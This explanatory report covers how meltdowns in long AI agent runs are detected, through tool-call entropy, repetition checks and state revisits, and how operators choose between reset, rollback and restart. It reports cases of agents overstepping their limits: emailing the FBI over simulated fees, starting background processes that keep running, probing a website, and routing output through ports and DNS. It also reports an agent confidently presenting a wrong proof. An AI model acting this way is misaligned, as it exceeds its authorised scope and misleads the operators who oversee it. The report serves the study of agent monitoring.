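# Detecting meltdowns in long AI agent runs, and choosing between stopping, resetting and rolling back

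## What is a meltdown in a long agent run?

In this report, an AI agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly calling tools and reading the results. The tools may read a file, run a command, search the web or send an email, and a long run can take hundreds or thousands of calls. Partway through some runs, the agent stops behaving coherently. It keeps repeating the same failed command, sits idle, or switches between tools with no visible plan. Researchers call this a meltdown. The operator then has to choose whether to let the agent continue, clear its context, return it to an earlier point or end the run.

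In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) looked for meltdowns in 23,392 runs by ten open models. They advise operators to respond to a meltdown by giving the agent a fresh context instead of giving up on the task, but they did not test this advice. Whether it is good advice depends a lot on what has gone wrong in the run, and understanding that requires knowing how an agent works.

### The agent loop

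An ordinary program called the harness runs the model in a loop. At each step, the harness builds the context, which is the text the model receives. It contains the task, a description of the available tools, and the record of earlier steps. The model writes a reply that contains a tool call, such as a request to open a particular file. The harness carries out the call, adds the result to the record, and gives the longer text back to the model. The loop ends when the model calls a tool that marks the task as finished, or when the run reaches a limit on steps or cost.

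Khanal and colleagues' main set-up is a plain version of this loop with seven tools. The agent can read a file, write a file, list a directory, run a command, search the web, fetch a web page, or finish. If the model replies with text and no tool call, the harness sends up to three reminders before ending the run.

The model carries only what is in its context from one step to the next. Long runs outgrow the context, so older material has to be dropped or condensed. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) passed only the last 30,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of the history to the model and gave the agent databases for keeping notes. Other harnesses replace older steps with a summary, which is known as compaction. Changes to the environment (the files, databases and web services that the agent acts on) persist even when the context no longer mentions them, so a file that the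 agent deleted at step 12 is still gone at step 400.

Suppose an agent receives a small billing program and an instruction to make one failing test pass. It lists the directory, reads the test and the module it covers, and finds a function that mixes up day and month. It rewrites the function and runs the test. This is healthy work, and it would still be healthy if the agent had misread the module and changed the wrong line.

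The test fails again, this time because a configuration file is missing. The agent enters a loop, running the test five more times without changing anything and getting the same message each time. It then searches the web for date standards, lists the directory, writes a file of notes, reads the licence, and fetches the documentation of an unrelated library. Each of these calls is new and could be sensible in another run, but none uses the result of the call before it or relates to the missing file.

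### What counts as a meltdown

Khanal and colleagues define a meltdown as a transition from coherent, though possibly mistaken, progress to incoherent behavior, in which the agent loops over the same tool calls, contradicts what it observed earlier, or invents tool outputs. The definition is based on the agent's behavior and not the task's outcome, so a run can fail without a meltdown and could also succeed after one.

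Many failures are coherent from beginning to end. In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026) put 16 current models in charge of buying produce for a simulated wholesaler over 90 days. Only three did better on average than a fixed buying rule. GPT-6 Astra, which had the highest average profit, noted in one run that broccoli had sold out seven days in a row. It kept ordering well below what suppliers offered, and was out of broccoli on nine of the next ten days. Such understocking was common. In 107 of 136 cases where a model had written down its own forecast of demand, it stocked less than 60% of the forecast.

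It seems better to call this a bad policy that the agent followed consistently than a meltdown. The agent arguably contradicted itself by ignoring its own note, and the definition lists self-contradiction. But its buying followed the same orderly pattern before and after the note, so there was no transition. If an operator cleared the context, the agent would probably follow the same policy again.

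Slow progress can also look like a meltdown. An agent that checks every minute whether a long build has finished is right to make the same call many times. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) handles this case by counting a step as a loop only if the agent repeats an earlier tool call with identical arguments and gets back an identical observation. A repeated call that returns something new isn't a loop. In one of the paper's runs, a small open model, Qwen3-8B, had to find unvisited servers on a grid and mark each as visited. It issued the same search three times without marking the server that the search returned, so it received the same coordinates each time.

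This rule is easy to apply, but a single repeat anywhere in the run is enough to meet it. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, where the harness compressed the history, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 48% of its runs that contained a loop and 12% of those that did not. Since about half of the runs with a loop still succeeded, one loop is a warning but hardly a meltdown by itself.

The rule is also too strict in one respect. *The cognitive companion* (2026) points out that an agent can vary its wording each time and still revisit the same ground without getting closer to its goal. The definition of a loop should therefore include equivalent actions as well as identical ones, though a person or another model then has to judge which actions are equivalent.

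Exploration is the hardest of these to distinguish from a meltdown, because searching unfamiliar material involves dead ends and returns. *TIDE* (2026) separates the two by treating the run as a path through states of the environment. The agent completes a cycle when it returns to a state it has already visited. A cycle may be useful, since the agent can then take a new route, but it becomes a loop if the agent immediately repeats it.

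Meltdowns are harder to judge when the agent doesn't repeat itself. *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026) reports a search for excessive exploration in 1,350 coding-agent runs. An automatic screen flagged suspicious steps in 935 of them, but closer assessment cleared more than half of those and confirmed the problem in 400, or 29.6% of all runs. The problem did not simply become more common as tasks got harder.

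*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes between an agent that makes no progress, one that makes progress but is unsure of its course, and one that lacks a capability its task needs. The third may show every outward sign of being stuck, but it is not in a meltdown, and changing its context won't help because a fresh copy would lack the same capability.

*Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) uses "meltdown" in a second sense, for unsafe behaviour after a harmless error, such as probing a website because one of its pages was missing. Below, the word always means the loss of coherence.

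### Two things called entropy

Much of the work on detecting meltdowns relies on Shannon entropy, a measure of how evenly something is spread over a set of possibilities. If possibility *i* has share pᵢ, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

and with the logarithm to base 2 the unit is the bit. Take the last five tool calls of an agent and let pᵢ be the share that went to tool *i*. If all five went to one tool, that tool has a share of 1, the logarithm of 1 is 0, and the entropy is 0 bits. If they went to five different tools, each has a share of 0.2, and the entropy is log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits, which is the most that five calls can give.

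In the two bad stretches of the billing example, running the same test five times gives an entropy of 0 bits, and the disorganised stretch gives 2.32. The healthy opening (one listing, two reads, one write, one command) has 1.92 bits, much closer to the disorganised stretch than to the loop. Good work also uses a mix of tools, so high entropy alone isn't a sign of trouble. Khanal and colleagues try to avoid this problem by looking for entropy that is both high and rising.

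The literature also applies the same formula to the model's token probabilities. Before a model writes each token, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The entropy of those probabilities is 1 bit when two continuations are equally likely and almost 0 when one is nearly certain. Computed over the words of the agent's next action, this is token-level action entropy, and it measures how uncertain the model is about what to write. Tool-call entropy measures how mixed the agent's recent calls have been. Either can be high while the other is low. An agent may run five shell commands in a row, each barely more likely than several alternatives, and have high token-level entropy but a tool-call entropy of 0 bits. The reverse happens when it uses five different tools with hardly any doubt at each step. A claim that "entropy rises before failure" is therefore ambiguous unless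 it specifies which entropy it means.

### Some documented meltdowns

The best-known cases come from early 2025, when Backlund and Petersson had models run a simulated vending machine business. The business started with $500 and paid a fee of $2 a day. The agent ordered goods by email and directed a second program, called a sub-agent, to fill the machine. Each model got five runs of up to 2,000 messages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average final net worth of $2,218, compared with $844 for the one human who tried the task.

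The same model also had the most dramatic collapse, in its shortest run of about 18 simulated days. The agent treated an order as delivered before it had arrived and told the sub-agent to stock the machine, which produced errors. Waiting for the delivery notice would have solved the problem. Instead, the agent searched for a support team that did not exist and sent emails about a critical system failure. At message 245 it announced that the business was closing. When the daily fee continued to be charged, it reported the charges to the FBI as a financial crime. When the harness prompted it to continue, it replied that there was no longer a business to operate. The run lasted until message 1,076, so more than three quarters of the messages came after the closure notice.

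The worst run of o3-mini, an OpenAI model, started from the same misunderstanding about a delivery, but the agent then spent about 1,300 messages writing that it would now advance to the next day, without issuing the call to do so. *OpenResearcher* (2026) describes a similar failure in a research agent. Over 100 turns, the agent kept announcing searches but carried out only one, at turn 72, and its final answer was empty. A measure based on tool calls has almost no data in such a run.

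Agents sometimes recover from a meltdown, though Backlund and Petersson say this is rare. In one run, an agent based on Gemini 2.0 Flash declared its vending business a failure at message 245 and did nothing useful for about 800 messages. Then it reread an old email, noticed from the date that its goods had arrived after it tried to stock them, restocked, and made some sales.

They also checked whether the agents broke down because their context had filled up. On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped selling 51 days after its 30,000-token context was full, and Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped 86 days before. Across nine models, the correlation between the day the context filled and the day sales stopped was 0.167. This mostly rules out a full context as the sole cause, although nine models is a small sample and the end of sales is only a rough proxy for breaking down.

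Andon Labs, the company behind the benchmark, has since built a harder successor, which Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page describes as a full simulated year with adversarial suppliers. The models tested on the original benchmark are old now, but newer models have bad runs too. Anthropic's 2026 system card (a developer's report on a model's tests and behaviour) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a run in which the agent had a simple question to answer, but its tool for running commands returned no output. The agent made 847 attempts. It tried to pass the output through file names, network ports and the internet's address look-up system, and it left comments in its code that called the attempts desperate. Towards the end it wrote and rewrote an apology.

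It is unclear whether this run was a meltdown. Under the strict rule of Chen and colleagues, much of it was not even a loop, because the workarounds differed from one another. The first dozen attempts look like decent troubleshooting. By the eight hundredth, the agent was plainly getting nowhere, but it would be hard to name the attempt at which it stopped troubleshooting reasonably. The definition refers to a transition, and real runs do not always have a sharp one.

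A second case from Anthropic is even messier because the loop and the ordinary wrong answer occur in the same run. The model had to prove an inequality that could not be proved. It settled on a trivial special case, reworked that approach 56 times, and then confidently presented a wrong proof.

### Four ways to respond

An operator or an automated harness can respond to a failing run in four ways, which differ in what they do to the context and the environment. The third has two versions, depending on how far back it takes the run.

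| Response | Context | Environment |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | Stays, perhaps shortened by compaction | Stays as it is |
| Context reset | Goes, apart from any notes passed on | Stays as it is |
| Rollback | Returns to a checkpoint, a saved earlier state | Returns to the same checkpoint |
| Full restart | Returns to the start, with or without lessons from earlier attempts | Returns to the start |
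| Abandonment | No longer in use | Stays as it is, unless someone cleans up |

Suppose the billing agent had also overwritten the module it repaired earlier, during its disorganised stretch. A context reset removes the record of the confusion but leaves the module damaged, and the agent won't know what caused the damage unless the notes include an explanation. A rollback to just after the good repair undoes the damage, but it also erases the knowledge that rerunning the test was useless, so the agent may well rerun it. A full restart discards both the confusion and the repair. Abandoning the run before the damage would have left the repair in the files, where a person could pick it up.

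Khanal and colleagues advise saving the state of the current subtask, opening a fresh context and continuing from the last verified checkpoint. They call this a context reset. By the table's definitions, it could be either a reset or a rollback, because they do not say whether to undo file changes made after the checkpoint.

The wholesale simulation by Bansal and colleagues uses both context resets and checkpoints. Each simulated morning, the agent starts a new conversation with only its saved notes, while the stock, debts and customers stay as they were at the end of the previous day. This reset happens on a schedule, whether or not the agent has had a meltdown. The researchers can also use the checkpoint from any saved morning to replay the business with a different decision.

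Outside a simulation, a rollback works only as far as the operator can restore the environment. A folder of files is easy to copy and put back. But *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that agents with access to email, chat and a file system readily started background processes with no condition for stopping. Such a process keeps running after the agent's context has been cleared. A sent email is even harder to undo. If the vending agent had been connected to a real mail server, restoring a checkpoint would not have recalled its report to the FBI.

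## How is a meltdown detected from the tools an agent calls?

An operator has to notice that a run has gone wrong before choosing a response such as a reset or a rollback. Nobody can read thousands of runs as they happen, so researchers look for signs that a program can check. The easiest evidence to get is the list of tools the agent has called. Every harness carries out the calls, so it has this list even when the company hosting the model reveals nothing about the model's internal state.

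Khanal and colleagues built a detector that uses only the names of the tools an agent calls, not what the agent wrote, which file it opened or what the tools returned. It outputs the meltdown onset point, the step at which a run is supposed to have turned incoherent. On the longest tasks, it flagged up to 19% of a single model's runs. Their advice about resets depends on which runs it flags.

### The runs behind the detector

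The study has 396 tasks, grouped by how long a person would need for them: up to 5 minutes, 5 to 30 minutes, 30 minutes to two hours, and two hours or more. Each group contains 33 tasks in software engineering, 33 in web research and 33 in document processing. A short software task is to fix one indexing error, and a very long one is to move a codebase from Python 2 to Python 3. A short document task is to convert a 20-row table to another format, and a very long one is to merge five interlinked technical specifications into one document and resolve the contradictions between them.

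The ten open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) ranged from Llama 3.1 8B, with 8 billion parameters, to Kimi K2.5, with a trillion. Each model attempted each task three times in the plain loop and three times in another harness, where the agent could also save notes that the harness inserted into every later prompt. Khanal and colleagues planned 23,760 runs and report 23,392 completed ones after removing duplicates. They set the temperature to 0.7, which makes a model's choices vary between attempts. Every run began with a fresh copy of the task's files, and only the web research tasks used the live internet.

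Programs scored the results wherever possible, giving partial credit for three to six subtasks. In one task, a web application sends a separate database query for every order. The agent earned 0.25 for finding the cause, 0.35 for a fix that reduced the queries, 0.20 for keeping the data intact and 0.20 for passing the tests. The detector neither affects nor uses this score.

How long a task takes a person is a poor guide to how many tool calls an agent needs for it. Document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 calls, whereas software tasks of the same length need 15 to 25. The detector can't flag anything in a run with too few calls.

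### How the rule works

After each step *t*, the detector computes H(t), the tool-call entropy of the agent's last five calls. The meltdown onset point is the first step at which two conditions hold together:

H(t) > 1.711 bits

H(t) − H(t − 5) > 0.000 bits

The second condition compares the latest five calls with the five before them. If no step meets both conditions, the run counts as free of meltdown. The rule marks only where a meltdown begins, so a flagged agent may have recovered two steps later.

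Khanal and colleagues do not work out what 1.711 bits means for a window of five calls. The arithmetic in the rest of this section is this report's own, based on their definitions. Five calls can divide between tools in only seven ways, so the entropy can take only seven values.

| How the five calls divide | Different tools | Entropy (bits) | Above 1.711? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0 | No |
| 4 + 1 | 2 | 0.72 | No |
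| 3 + 2 | 2 | 0.97 | No |
| 3 + 1 + 1 | 3 | 1.37 | No |
| 2 + 2 + 1 | 3 | 1.52 | No |
| 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 | 4 | 1.92 | Yes |
| 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 | 5 | 2.32 | Yes |

The first condition means that the agent used at least four different tools in its last five calls. Three tools give at most log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits, which is below the threshold, while four or more always exceed it. A threshold of 1.6 or 1.9 would flag exactly the same windows, so the three decimal places in 1.711 make the detector look more finely tuned than it is.

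The second condition has less effect than Khanal and colleagues intended. They added it so that the detector would flag a spike in entropy but not an agent that was legitimately exploring, whose entropy might stay high for a long time. But they set the required rise to zero. Suppose the first window in a run to exceed 1.711 bits ends at call 10 or later. The window five calls earlier cannot have exceeded the threshold, or it would have been the first, so entropy has risen and the second condition is met automatically. The condition can therefore prevent a run from being flagged only if the agent used four or more tools in some window within its first nine calls.

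Because the detector compares against an earlier window, it also can't flag a run with fewer than ten calls. The earliest median onset in the study's results is step 10, which is consistent with this minimum. Khanal and colleagues report that a successful short bug fix typically takes 4 to 6 steps and converting the small table takes 3 to 5, so an agent that does these tasks well finishes before the detector can flag it. A low meltdown rate on short tasks is therefore weak evidence that the agents stayed coherent.

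### What the rule flags and what it misses

An agent that runs the same failing command 20 times has an entropy of 0 bits in every window, so the detector never flags the run. The same is true of an agent that makes 20 web searches with slightly different wording. Some other detectors treat a fall in entropy as the warning sign, which suits these cases better.

A competent agent can trigger the detector. Suppose an agent reads six files to understand a bug, lists a directory, reads one more file, writes a fix, runs the tests and finishes. When it runs the tests, at call 10, its last five calls (two reads, a listing, a write and a command) score 1.92 bits. The five before them were all reads and scored 0, so the detector records the onset of a meltdown. One call later, the last five calls are all different (list, read, write, run and finish) and score the maximum of 2.32 bits.

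The detector does somewhat better on the billing agent from the earlier example, which made five sensible calls, reran the same test five times, and then called unrelated tools. Entropy passes the threshold at call 13, when the last five calls are two test runs, a search, a listing and a write. The detector correctly flags the meltdown, but it does so seven calls after the loop began, and only because the agent stopped rerunning the test and started making more varied calls.

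Oddly, Khanal and colleagues describe meltdown largely as looping. They explain the high entropy of strong models partly by saying that these models repeatedly call the same tool with small changes to the arguments, but this would push tool-call entropy towards 0. Their other suggestion, that the models explore parts of the task that lead nowhere, could explain the high entropy. The definition of meltdown also includes agents that contradict earlier observations or invent tool outputs, and neither can be detected from a list of tool names.

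Even the paper's own example of disorganised tool use (read, write, read, search, read, write) is not flagged. It uses only three tools, so it cannot score high enough. Its first five calls score 1.37 bits and its last five score 1.52.

The detector generally flags dispersed tool calls and misses loops, but it can catch a loop that is long enough. An agent that repeatedly lists, reads, writes and runs scores 1.92 bits in every window, and the detector will flag it if the agent was using a narrower mix of tools before.

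A more basic limitation is that the formula ignores the order of calls. Shuffling the five calls of a sensible sequence leaves the entropy unchanged. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) reduced each run in twelve public collections to a sequence of action types and found that knowing the previous action lowers the entropy of the next by 51 to 68%. Much of what makes an agent's work look organised is in these transitions, such as writing a file and then testing it. The formula discards them because it uses only each tool's share of the five calls.

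A threshold chosen for one set of seven tools may be of little use in a different harness. Cho and colleagues used the runs of four models on tau2-bench, a customer-service benchmark, to build a single map of which actions can follow which, and every model's runs fitted it completely. They take this as evidence that the harness shapes the pattern of actions more than the model does. In a harness where the agent does everything through a single command-line tool, tool-call entropy is always 0 bits, however badly the run goes.

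The same problem arises within the study. Agents have six tools besides the one for finishing, but a software or document task may need only the four that handle files and commands. An agent choosing at random among all six would exceed the threshold for a flag in 56% of windows, compared with 23% if it chose among four, even though its behaviour would be equally senseless.

High tool entropy is at best a reason to look more closely. *Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior* (2026) interprets it as either broad exploration or an inability to select the right tool, and the value alone can't rule out either. The paper also notes that low entropy may be appropriate specialisation.

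### Where the threshold came from

A detector with these limits can still be useful if its flags are right often enough. To check this, people usually label some runs by hand and compare their labels with the detector's flags. Precision is the share of flagged runs that contained a meltdown, recall is the share of meltdowns that the detector flagged, and F1 combines the two into one score.

Khanal and colleagues give two accounts of how they set their thresholds. In the first, they hand-labeled meltdowns in a sample of 50 pilot runs, tried several pairs of thresholds, and kept the pair with the best F1. The appendix lists the candidates as 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 or 2.0 bits for the entropy and 0.2, 0.5 or 1.0 for the rise, but the values they used, 1.711 and 0.000, are not on the list.

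In the second account, the thresholds come from 1,590 runs on short tasks, through an automatic procedure that the paper doesn't describe. It is also unclear which runs these were. The full study planned 2,970 short runs for each harness (99 tasks, ten models, three attempts), so the 1,590 are either a subset of those or from another batch. A window of five calls can't have an entropy of 1.711, which suggests that the figure was calculated over many windows, as an average or an interpolation between two possible values.

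Labelled runs can show which cut-off best separates meltdowns from healthy work, whereas unlabelled short runs can only show what is normal on short tasks. A good agent often needs just a few calls on a short task, but an agent building a login system across several files may have good reason to behave differently. A flag based on the short-run baseline therefore means only that the run was unusual compared with short tasks.

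With an entropy threshold of 2.0 bits, the detector would flag only windows with five different tools. At 1.5 bits, it would also flag windows in which three tools split the calls 2 + 2 + 1. Requiring a rise of 0.5 bits would exclude the step from 1.52 to 1.92, which is 0.40 bits. Each of these changes would probably give a quite different meltdown rate from the study's.

Sotis, a software package that interrupts runaway agents, uses the lower threshold. It applies the entropy formula to five calls with a cut-off of 1.5 bits. This catches the paper's example of disorganised tool use, which scores 1.52 bits, but an agent that writes a change, runs it, reads the log, writes another change and runs that gets the same score. The developers add a separate check for exact loops, which any rule based on high entropy would need.

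No one has measured how accurate the original detector is. The paper's main text gives no precision or recall. The appendix has a table for them and F1 at windows of 3, 5, 7 and 10 calls, but its cells are blank, and a note defers the labelling to future work. So when the detector flags 19% of a model's runs, we can't tell whether most of those runs had a real meltdown or very few did. Khanal and colleagues say they release their code and the logs of every run, so someone else could label a sample of flagged and unflagged runs and fill in the table.

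The formal definition also has a less serious inconsistency. Its window runs from step *t* − 5 to step *t*, which is six calls, but it divides the counts by five. Taken literally, the shares add up to 1.2, and six calls to the same tool have an entropy of −0.32 bits, although entropy is never negative. This is presumably a slip in the notation, and it makes little difference to the detector. Whether the counts are divided by five or six, a six-call window exceeds 1.711 bits exactly when it contains at least four different tools, as a five-call window does. The longer window would give an agent one more call in which to reach four.

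The paper also states the maximum length of a run as 50 steps in one place and 70 in another. A longer run contains more windows, and each is another opportunity for a flag. The limit on input tokens may have mattered more. The harness stopped a run once it had used 120,000 tokens of input, and it sends the whole record to the model again at every step, so input adds up quickly. If the limit covers all the input over a run, and the record grows by 500 tokens a step, a run reaches the limit after about 21 steps. Some runs evidently lasted longer, because one of the reported median onsets is step 34. Others may have ended well before either step limit, so the data would not show what they would have done next.

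### The separate loop breaker

After a trial with 19 tasks, Khanal and colleagues added two safeguards, the token budget and a loop breaker, mainly to control costs. The loop breaker ends the run if the agent calls the same tool with the same arguments three times within six steps. Unlike the entropy rule, it takes the arguments into account, so it responds directly to repetition.

The billing agent ran the test at call 5 and repeated the identical command at calls 6 and 7. In the study's harness, the loop breaker would have ended the run there, before the disorganised stretch began. Because the run would have stopped before its tenth call, the entropy rule would have flagged no meltdown, even though the harness had stopped the agent for being stuck.

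Something similar could have happened many times in the study. The reported meltdown rates leave out exact loops, which the entropy rule mostly can't detect, and any run that would have gone from looping to disorder if the harness had let it continue. The paper doesn't report how many runs the loop breaker ended, so the rates can't be corrected. A model with a meltdown rate of 0% may have stayed coherent in every run, or it may have got stuck in exact loops and been cut off early.

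The breaker can also stop an agent that is working well. An agent fixing a stubborn bug might edit the code and then run the tests, three times in a row. The edits differ, but the test command is identical each time, so it occurs three times in six steps. As Khanal and colleagues describe the rule, the harness would end the run at the third test, even if that test passes. This pattern is probably more common in software tasks than in the others. Chen and colleagues' definition of a loop also requires the tool to return an identical result, so it would not count this as a loop as long as the test output changed.

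Some loops escape both rules. An agent might write the same change, run the same test, read the same log, and start again. Each call recurs every third step, so it occurs only twice in any six steps and the breaker doesn't fire. The three tools give an entropy of 1.52 bits, so the detector doesn't fire either. The agent can continue until it runs out of steps or tokens. An agent that keeps rephrasing one web search also escapes both rules, because its arguments are never identical and its entropy is always 0.

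Counting identical actions can also detect a meltdown late. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) describes an agent that had to find young cats in Seattle on a website whose location field already contained "Columbus, OH". The agent's text was added to the old entry instead of replacing it. The agent submitted the combined text at step 3 without checking, then tried repeatedly to correct the field, with the same result. The website environment's own repetition guard ended the run at step 16, after the third identical typing action. A monitor that tracked the rate of repeated actions, among other visible features of the run, had already crossed its alarm threshold at step 6.

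## Which other signals show that an agent is stuck?

Tool-call entropy uses only the names of the tools. A harness can also compare arguments and results, check whether the agent has returned to an earlier situation, measure how sure the model is of its next action, or ask another model to read the record. Each of these checks needs more information or computing than the one before. The crudest safeguard is a step limit, which needs very little of either. According to *The cognitive companion*, LangGraph, a framework for building agents, stops a run after 25 steps by default. This ends every runaway loop, but also any healthy run that needs more than 25 steps.

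### Exact repetition

OpenHands, a widely used open-source harness for coding agents, documents a "stuck detector" that is on by default. It checks everything since the user's last message for five patterns.

| Pattern | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Same action, same result | 4 times |
| Same action, ending in an error | 3 times |
| Messages from the agent with no user input or progress between them | 3 in a row |
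| Two action-and-result pairs in alternation | 6 cycles |
| Errors because the context is too long | Repeated, with no number given |

The billing agent ran the same failing test on calls 5 through 10. This detector would flag it at call 7 if the harness records a failed test as an error, or at call 8 if the harness records it as an ordinary result. The third pattern would cover the o3-mini vending agent, which kept announcing a call without making it, but only if the harness's prompts to continue didn't count as user input.

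When OpenHands compares actions, it ignores identifiers and timestamps but includes the reasoning the model wrote alongside each action. As documented, an agent that repeats one command but words its reasoning differently each time would not match. The list also doesn't include a cycle of three actions.

OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models, has a similar detector, which is off by default. It checks for repeated calls with the same inputs (including malformed ones), repeated requests to tools that run on OpenRouter's own servers, and repeated text.

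An agent that operates a screen can repeat an action without clicking exactly the same spot, because two clicks a few pixels apart usually do the same thing. *CANDID* (2026), a system for desktop agents, therefore counts actions of the same type as repeats if their targets lie within a set distance. Typed text still has to match exactly, because its content matters.

Even a perfect count of repeated commands does little to predict whether a run will succeed. *T1* (Yang, Shi et al., 2026) compares a model trained by reinforcement learning for terminal work with the version from before that training. Both had to download and build an old graphics program whose usual download site no longer had the file. The agent that failed repeated 6.5% of its 92 commands, and the one that succeeded repeated 7.0% of its 86. The successful agent switched to a mirror site. The failed agent correctly concluded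 that it needed another source but kept trying the original site, and each attempt added a web error page to its context. The context overflowed 51 times, and half of the agent's 100 turns contained only placeholder text from the harness.

In another of their cases, the successful agent repeated 48.7% of its commands and the failed one 59.1%. The task was to write one file that works as both Python and C, so a careful agent had to rerun the same two programs after every edit. The failed agent's mistake was leaving a compiled file in the folder. These are single runs chosen as case studies, and the two models had different limits on turns and context, so the runs can't establish how repetition relates to success in general. But they show that a repetition-rate threshold could stop a healthy run and miss a hopeless one. In the download case, the pattern for repeated context errors would have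 been the useful one.

### Returning to a situation already seen

A repeated action is more suspicious if nothing relevant has changed since the agent last tried it. *Stop Going in Circles* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes LoopRoute, a system based on this idea. By default, a decision model called Jev controls the agent. Jev scores a list of allowed actions in one pass and picks the best without writing out any reasoning, so it is fast and cheap to run but poor at planning.

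Before each action, LoopRoute describes the current situation by a few facts, such as the agent's location, what it is carrying and which actions are available. It leaves out the step number and the growing history because those change even inside a loop. If the agent has already taken the proposed action twice in that situation, LoopRoute blocks the third attempt, and a language model chooses up to two actions before Jev resumes.

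In one household task, Jev had to put a cooled tomato in a microwave. It put the tomato in without cooling it first, then kept examining, opening and closing the microwave. LoopRoute blocked the third examination at step 27. The language model opened the door and took the tomato out, and Jev completed the task at step 34. Without help, Jev had not finished the task by the 100-step limit.

Yu and colleagues tested seven language models as helpers in three text-based environments: household tasks (ALFWorld), navigation and retrieval (MapReader), and cooking games. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, and the two rows involving language models are averages across all seven models.

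| Who chooses the actions | Household | Navigation | Cooking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | 77.6 | 39.0 | 54.0 |
| Jev, with a blocked repeat replaced by its next-best action | 88.8 | 62.0 | 66.0 |
| Jev with LoopRoute | 98.6 | 99.1 | 84.1 |
| Language model throughout | 98.8 | 99.7 | 94.3 |

Preventing an agent from repeating itself may only lead it to take other useless actions, as the second row suggests. On the navigation tasks, replacing blocked actions cut the number of repeats beyond the threshold from 5,462 to 42, but this rule completed only 62% of the tasks. LoopRoute still had 282 such repeats and completed nearly all the tasks.

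The timing of the help seems to matter too. Success on the navigation tasks was 99% under LoopRoute but 74% when GLM-5.3 took over at random moments, about as often as LoopRoute would have called it. Timing may not explain the whole gap, because the random helper took one action before handing back control, while LoopRoute's took up to two. In a smaller test on 60 other tasks, waiting for one more repeat reduced successes from 53 to 47 and increased language model requests from 833 to 975.

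The signal predicted failure well on Jev's unaided runs. In navigation, Jev completed all 36 tasks without a third repeat and only 3 of the 64 with one. In the household tasks, all 30 failures contained a repeat, but so did 14 successes, which an operator would have lost by stopping every flagged run.

Loop detection can miss an irreversible mistake until it is too late to help. In the cooking games, LoopRoute with GPT-6 Astra as the helper lost 17 of 100 games, all because Jev had done something irreversible, such as ruining an ingredient, before there was a loop to detect. Astra won all 100 games when it played alone.

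These environments also suit the method unusually well, because each has a short list of actions and a situation that a few facts can describe. Even so, Yu and colleagues had to choose those facts separately for each environment. A coding agent's situation includes every file and running process. Including file contents in the description makes an old situation look new after a pointless edit, but leaving them out makes real progress look like no progress.

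### Falling entropy

Repetition rules can react only after the agent has started repeating itself, but a fall in token-level action entropy, the model's uncertainty about the words of its next action, may give earlier warning. In *A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents*, Duan, Shieh and colleagues found that this entropy declined gradually over tens to hundreds of turns before the repetition began. *TIDE* also reports remarkably low action entropy during the looping steps, which it interprets as overconfidence.

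Duan and colleagues turn the decline into an alarm by using a Mann–Whitney U test to compare a run's latest entropy values with values from healthy runs, meaning runs that did not loop. The test pairs every recent value with every healthy value and counts how often the recent one is lower. If the two groups don't differ, this should happen in about half of the pairs. In an invented example, the recent values are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 bits and the healthy ones are 0.35, 0.8, 1.1 and 1.5. The recent value is lower in 11 of the 12 pairs. If all seven values came from the same source, only 2 of the 35 ways to split them into groups of three and four would give at least 11 such pairs, a probability of about 6%. With longer windows, the test can detect a much smaller shift.

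The test uses only the order of the values, so one extreme step can't dominate the result. But it assumes that the values are independent, and values from consecutive agent steps rarely are, so the result is better used as a score than as the probability of a false alarm. The method also needs the model's token probabilities, which a harness can't always get from a hosted model.

Duan and colleagues tried two interventions: adaptive temperature, which makes the model's choices more random, and summarisation, a form of compaction. The table shows the percentage of runs that looped.

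| Model | No intervention | Adaptive temperature | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klear-8B-SFT | 26.7 | 22.9 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 13.7 | 8.2 | 9.6 |

Adaptive temperature removed only 40% of the larger model's loops and 14% of the smaller model's. A lower loop rate doesn't necessarily mean more completed tasks, as the navigation results above show. Duan and colleagues prefer summarisation because it better preserved the accuracy of strong models, even though it removed fewer loops.

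A stuck agent may also use a narrower range of tools. *Tool-Entropy Collapse* (Vicentino, 2026), a working paper from the OpenInterpretability project, covers 99 runs of Qwen3.6-27B on software tasks. In 20 of the 59 failures, the agent never called the tool that ends the run, although a classifier reading the model's internal activations rated the work as successful. Vicentino calls this wandering. Nearly all of these agents had produced a patch, but they kept alternating between running tests and viewing files. Their median tool entropy, a measure of how varied their tool use was, was 0.41 times that of successful runs. In public collections of runs, the ratio was 0.41 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.71 for GPT-5.

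The paper's headline result comes from a detector that combines tool entropy with a rule that searches the agent's text. It caught 70% of wandering runs and wrongly flagged 5% of successful ones. Tool entropy alone caught 55% at the same false alarm rate, according to a LessWrong post by Vicentino that the site's moderators rejected. The combined detector was tested on only 20 wandering and 40 successful runs, so it made 14 catches and raised 2 false alarms. This report calculates 95% intervals of about 48 to 85% for the catch rate and 1 to 17% for the false alarm rate.

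The current version of *Tool-Entropy Collapse* is more cautious than the previous one. It no longer calls the signal a breakthrough. It now draws attention to the 20 runs and says that the matching ratios in Qwen and Llama need independent replication. It also reports that tool entropy did not distinguish agents that gave up from those that succeeded in a METR collection covering more than 15 kinds of task. A follow-up note, *No Better Than Behavioral* (2026), weakens the case for early warning. Given a random pair of runs, one wandering and one not, the detector ranks them correctly 89% of the time when it can use late evidence and 69% of the time with an early version of the measure, compared with 50% for guessing.

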